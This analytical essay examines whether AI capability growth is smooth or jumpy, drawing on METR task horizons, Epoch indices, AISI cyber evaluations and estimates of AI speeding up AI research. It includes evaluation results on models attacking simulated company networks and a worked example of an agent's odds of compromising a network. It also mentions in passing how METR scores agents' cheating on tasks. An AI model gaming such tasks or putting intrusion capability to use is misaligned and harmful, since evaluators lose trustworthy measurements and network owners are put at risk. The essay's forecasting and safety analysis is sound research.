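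AISI could not say how far above the trend the two models were, because its task suite had become too easy. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five, even though AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

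AISI's harder tests simulated attacks on undefended company networks. In April, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten attempts.

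Epoch found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and that the version Anthropic launched in April was much stronger. Part of the gain therefore came during the development of a single model, but a record with one point per release would show all of it on one date. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview also comes from an early version. According to AISI, including that estimate shortens the doubling time of METR's 80% horizons since late 2024 only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0 months.

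GPT-5.5 was months ahead of trend at hacking, but its general capability improved by about as much as expected. On Epoch's general index, it scored 2.2 points more than GPT-5.4, which was released seven weeks earlier, and the trend predicts a gain of 1.9 points over that time. Yet AISI regards hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. Both can be true if exploiting a flaw requires several skills at once, so that a small improvement in each produces a large improvement in the result.

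In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argued that Mythos did not break the trend after allowing for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break itself. Later releases will provide better evidence. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking, which fits a one-off rise better than a lasting increase in pace, though two months is a short time to judge by.

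### Gemini 4 Argon and Google's catching up

Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, from autumn 2026, may show a break on the company's internal capability index. Decrypt reported in October that the model scored above the index's otherwise steady upward trend. DeepMind attributed the extra gain to more computing power and organisational investment. The model's safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states in a section heading that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end.

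Outside measurements suggest that Argon was a bigger jump for Google than for AI as a whole. It scored 53 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. That is 23 points above Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 12 above its best smaller model. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the same score to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released four weeks earlier, so Argon did not raise the best available score.

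Google had fallen behind. By the end of July, its highest score on Epoch's index was still 154.6, from February's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 in June. At 14 points a year, that gap is nearly seven months of progress. A company that catches up in one release shows a large jump in its own scores even if the frontier is advancing smoothly. METR's trend avoids this problem because it includes only record-setting models.

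DeepMind's account of the cause has since become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This doesn't strictly contradict the October finding, because AI could be doing much of the work needed to keep progress on its existing trend without yet making it faster.

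## Why growth might be smooth, and what could make it jump

If analysts had a theory of why horizons double, they could predict which releases should bring jumps and check those predictions against measured horizons. The simplest theory is that a long task is a chain of steps, and the agent has to get every step right.

### Small errors in long chains

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent fails at each step with probability ε. If a single failure ruins the task and the steps are independent, the chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. The 50% horizon, counted in steps, is the n at which this chance equals one half:

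n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

The approximation holds when ε is small. For the 80% horizon, the constant is 0.22 instead of 0.69. Either way, halving the error per step doubles the horizon.

| Error per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 1% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

Raising an agent's reliability per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can complete. If the error rate per step halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months. If each step is a minute of human work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes corresponds to one failure in about 85 steps, and the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026 corresponds to one in about 2,300.

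The theory still has to explain why errors would fall exponentially. The usual answer is computing power, or compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, start from scaling laws, the observed regularities that link a language model's training compute to how well it predicts text. They derive an error rate that falls as a power of compute:

ε ≈ k·C^(−a)

where C is training compute and k and a are constants. If developers multiply C by the same factor every year, ε shrinks by a constant factor every year too, and the horizon grows exponentially.

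This derivation gives the right shape but far too slow a pace. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much compute. Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, so a 90-fold increase takes more than three years. Horizons have doubled every seven months or faster, so most of the growth must come from elsewhere, such as better algorithms, more relevant training data and longer reasoning. The figure of 90 also describes models that predict text, whereas an agent can run its code, see it fail and fix it. Smooth growth therefore requires all these other improvements to arrive steadily, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that.

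The assumption that steps are independent and equally risky is only roughly right. The philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate fits METR's results reasonably well but makes success fall too quickly on long tasks. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found about a fifth. Part of the reason is probably that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. For example, one task is to find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. David Rein of METR told the AXRP podcast that he considers it more a test of expertise than of a long series of actions. An agent's success may depend mostly on whether it knows which published attack to adapt.

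### Sudden gains on single tasks

An agent can go from never succeeding at a task to always succeeding in one release. Nguyen and Fithian found that models usually pass all or fail all of their attempts at a task, so these sudden gains may be common. The horizon can still rise gradually because it averages over the whole suite of tasks.

Lewis estimates that doubling the horizon corresponds to passing about 14 more of the 228 tasks. If a model masters each task separately and at random, the number of new tasks it passes will typically vary by √14, or about four, which is roughly a quarter of a doubling. But if the tasks come in groups of five, and one new skill lets the model pass a whole group, the typical variation is about eight tasks, or 0.6 doublings. Averaging over tasks therefore smooths the trend less as the tasks share more skills.

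Claude Opus 4.6's sudden success on four RE-Bench tasks may be a small example of a jump caused by improvement in one skill, since all four reward skill at optimisation. Improvement in a skill that nearly every long task requires would have a much larger effect. For instance, if an agent that fails at 1% of steps learns to notice and repair half of its failures, its horizon doubles at once. Reasoning training is the main candidate for such a change, and Epoch AI found both a one-off gain and a steeper trend when reasoning models arrived.

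### Reinforcement learning as a temporary burst

Reinforcement learning could also have raised the growth rate for a limited time. When developers first applied it to reasoning, it used a small share of their training compute, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total.

Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and the compute used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold, starting from 2% of the total. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 5% after one year, 12.5% after two, 31% after three and 78% after four. Soon after that, growth in reinforcement learning compute has to slow from tenfold a year to fourfold, or from 3.3 doublings a year to two. If horizons depended only on this compute and doubled whenever it did, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to six. Longer reasoning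 has a similar limit, because it makes every task slower and more expensive for users.

The gains from such a burst would last even after growth slowed. Two years of doubling every 3.6 months would leave horizons more than nine times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. By 2030, the trend might look like two parallel lines joined by a steep stretch, which is close to a level shift.

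The early-2026 forecast of a slowdown relied on this argument. The November figures from Kinniment and colleagues don't support that forecast so far, but a trend fitted to many models responds slowly to a change in the last few. If the 27-hour horizon belongs to a model from early September, growth since Claude Opus 4.6 has been slower, though the change of task suite may explain that.

The forum writer dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute is now very high and may be impossible to double again. If so, the slowdown should appear during 2027 unless another source of progress takes over.

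By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt observed, much larger training runs had brought no very large jumps. A reader objected that GPT-5 was a poor test of whether scaling produces jumps, because OpenAI may have designed it to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. ryan_greenblatt also thought GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a substantially better pretrained model, meaning one with better initial training on text. GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a developer greatly expanded both pretraining and the training that follows it at once.

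From o3 to the 27-hour model, horizons doubled every 4.0 to 4.4 months, depending on which suite's figure is used for o3. This doesn't fit the suggestion in the same post that the faster growth of 2025 might be a one-time bump at o3, followed by growth close to the historical rate. ryan_greenblatt's forecast of a doubling every 170 days would have put the leading horizon at 11 to 18 hours by September 2026. ryan_greenblatt was right that scaling had not yet produced large jumps, but underestimated how fast horizons would grow without them.

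### AI systems that speed up AI research

Another possible cause is that AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. METR studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on compute, staffing and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The comparison uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

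The result depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

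Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

#### One speed-up or two?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the commenter nostalgebraist offers another explanation. On Epoch's index, the frontier's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nostalgebraist attributes that change to OpenAI's models alone, since Anthropic's show no speed-up that year. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, after which it caught up with OpenAI and became the frontier. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the frontier isn't moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic's speed-up could simply come from large-scale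 reinforcement learning, which benefited OpenAI a year earlier.

Revenue is an example of how such a shift between companies can affect a total. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increases, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company grows any faster.

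The two explanations lead to different predictions. If AI assistance is the cause, growth in the task horizons of OpenAI's models should speed up a second time, because its researchers use coding agents heavily too. If Anthropic was catching up in reinforcement learning, OpenAI's pace should stay roughly constant and Anthropic's should eventually slow.

The measured horizons can be used to roughly check the size of the speed-up. On TH1.1, METR estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023. The table starts from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon in November 2025 and shows where the leading horizon would have been in early September 2026 at three rates of growth. It assumes that a faster rise on the index shortens the doubling time proportionally.

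| Pace after November 2025 | Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.3 months | 22 hours |
| 1.4 times as fast | 3.1 months | 41 hours |
| 1.9 times as fast | 2.3 months | 86 hours |

The measured horizon of 27 hours is closest to the first row and within measurement error of the second. It is about 1.7 doublings below the third, which is hard to explain by measurement error alone. But METR's estimate of 1.9 applies only to Anthropic and includes its unreleased models, so the public frontier could have accelerated less. A harder task suite would also lower the measured horizon.

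#### Why the result would be a curve

Even if AI assistance is the main cause, it should be more likely to steepen the trend gradually than to produce a sudden jump. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, and the increase in total research effort produces more capable models. Each pass through the loop takes time because researchers have to learn how to use a new model, and their ideas affect performance only after the next round of training.

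Suppose each doubling of the horizon makes research 20% faster. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the next four take 3.0, 2.5, 2.1 and 1.7 months. After two doublings, the horizon is only 0.17 doublings above a steady exponential, far too little to measure. After five, which take about 13 months, it is 1.4 doublings above, enough to stand out from the error in a single comparison, even though no release along the way would look like a break.

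How much the curve bends depends on what limits research. If experiments need scarce compute, adding more AI researchers may help very little. Davidson thinks METR's result counts against strong versions of this view, because progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. Compute could still become the limit later, particularly if the best new algorithms work only in very large models, and the curve would then flatten again. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop doesn't keep accelerating, which would steepen the curve without making it jump.

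Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a much sharper acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate from METR's estimates that AI assistance alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect an AI that outperforms the best human research teams to arrive in 2027. If they are right, doubling times should shrink noticeably in the next few measurements.

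### How release schedules create steps

Continuous progress inside a company reaches the public only when it releases a model. If horizons double every D months, a model released m months after the last one should have a horizon 2^(m/D) times as long.

| Months since last release | Factor at 3.6 months per doubling | Factor at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
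| 6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

At the recent pace, a company that waits six months between releases will more than triple the longest task horizon of its public models without any breakthrough. Measured in doublings, the time between releases alone accounts for more than half of the increase that Cotra reported from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

The public sees larger jumps in task horizon when a company keeps some of its models for internal use. Suppose it finishes a new model every two months, each with a horizon about 1.5 times as long as the last. If it releases only every third model, the public sees the horizon grow by a factor of about 3.2 in one step instead of three smaller ones. A change in the delay between finishing and releasing a model can also produce a jump. If one model waits three months and the next comes out immediately, three months of progress can appear within days.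 A constant delay doesn't have this effect, because it moves every release date by the same amount.

Whether there seems to be a jump at Claude Mythos Preview can depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says one can argue from public models alone for a jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks that argument fails when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and that the trend itself is steeper. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos also fits quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. Both accounts include faster growth, but they differ on whether there was also a jump.

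The same chart gives a rough idea of how far ahead the unreleased models were. In two cases, an internal model shares a date with a public one and scores 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the current trend of 29 points a year. dprkay treats each pair as versions of the same underlying model. If that is right, the differences in score show how much a little more training adds, and the gap to an entirely new internal model could be much larger.

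A developer's choice of model size can create steps too. Mythos Preview is in a larger model class than the Opus series. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on Anthropic's usual compute trend, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below that trend. If so, a step would appear because Anthropic had released smaller models for a while and then a large one.

Later measurements put some limit on how big the jump was. One conversion of Mythos Preview's index score into a time horizon gave 87 hours, 2.9 doublings more than Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. Seven months later, the longest horizon METR reported for a public model was 27 hours. The new suite may be harder, and Mythos Preview was never generally available, but a jump that large in general task length should have been more visible in the models that followed.

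### Danger thresholds

An agent's effects in the world might change less gradually than its horizon, which matters to developers who tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Suppose a harmful project, such as breaking into a network and keeping control of it, would take a skilled person 100 hours. If every step carries the same risk of failure, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 0.3% of the time, and one with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 8% of the time. Someone who can make twenty independent attempts would go from a 6% chance of at least one success to an 80% chance. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow smoothly from 12 to 27 hours in just over four months.

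METR's logistic curve implies a much smaller change. With a β of 0.6, the success rate on a single attempt rises only from 14% to 24%. Repeated attempts also help less than the calculation assumes, because an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again. Which account is more accurate depends on how success rates fall on tasks several times longer than the horizon, where METR has the least data.

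A threshold can also depend on a skill that the overall horizon hardly reflects. Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend in hacking, and a smooth average over many kinds of task could hide such a lead.

A jump in the horizon does not prove that an agent has become dangerous. The jump can come from results on four tasks, or from how METR scores cheating. An agent may also complete much longer programming tasks and still lack something that a harmful project requires, such as good judgment when no program can check its work. The importance of a longer horizon also depends on how the agent is used. Fogelson and colleagues compare an engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours with one who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. As success within those few hours approaches 100%, the first engineer gains less and less from better models, while the second keeps benefiting.

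Some thresholds concern the pace of progress instead of its level. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes Anthropic's own threshold, which counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this condition imminently. Cotra, who took no part in METR's study, thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is consistent with either view, and narrowing it will take months of further releases.

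METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes how models can cross such a threshold without a visible event. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer that waits for a jump before tightening its safeguards could miss a crossing like this. At the recent pace, a developer that tests only at public releases six months apart would have to prepare for an agent with three times the horizon of the last one it tested. Its own staff might already have been using that agent for months.
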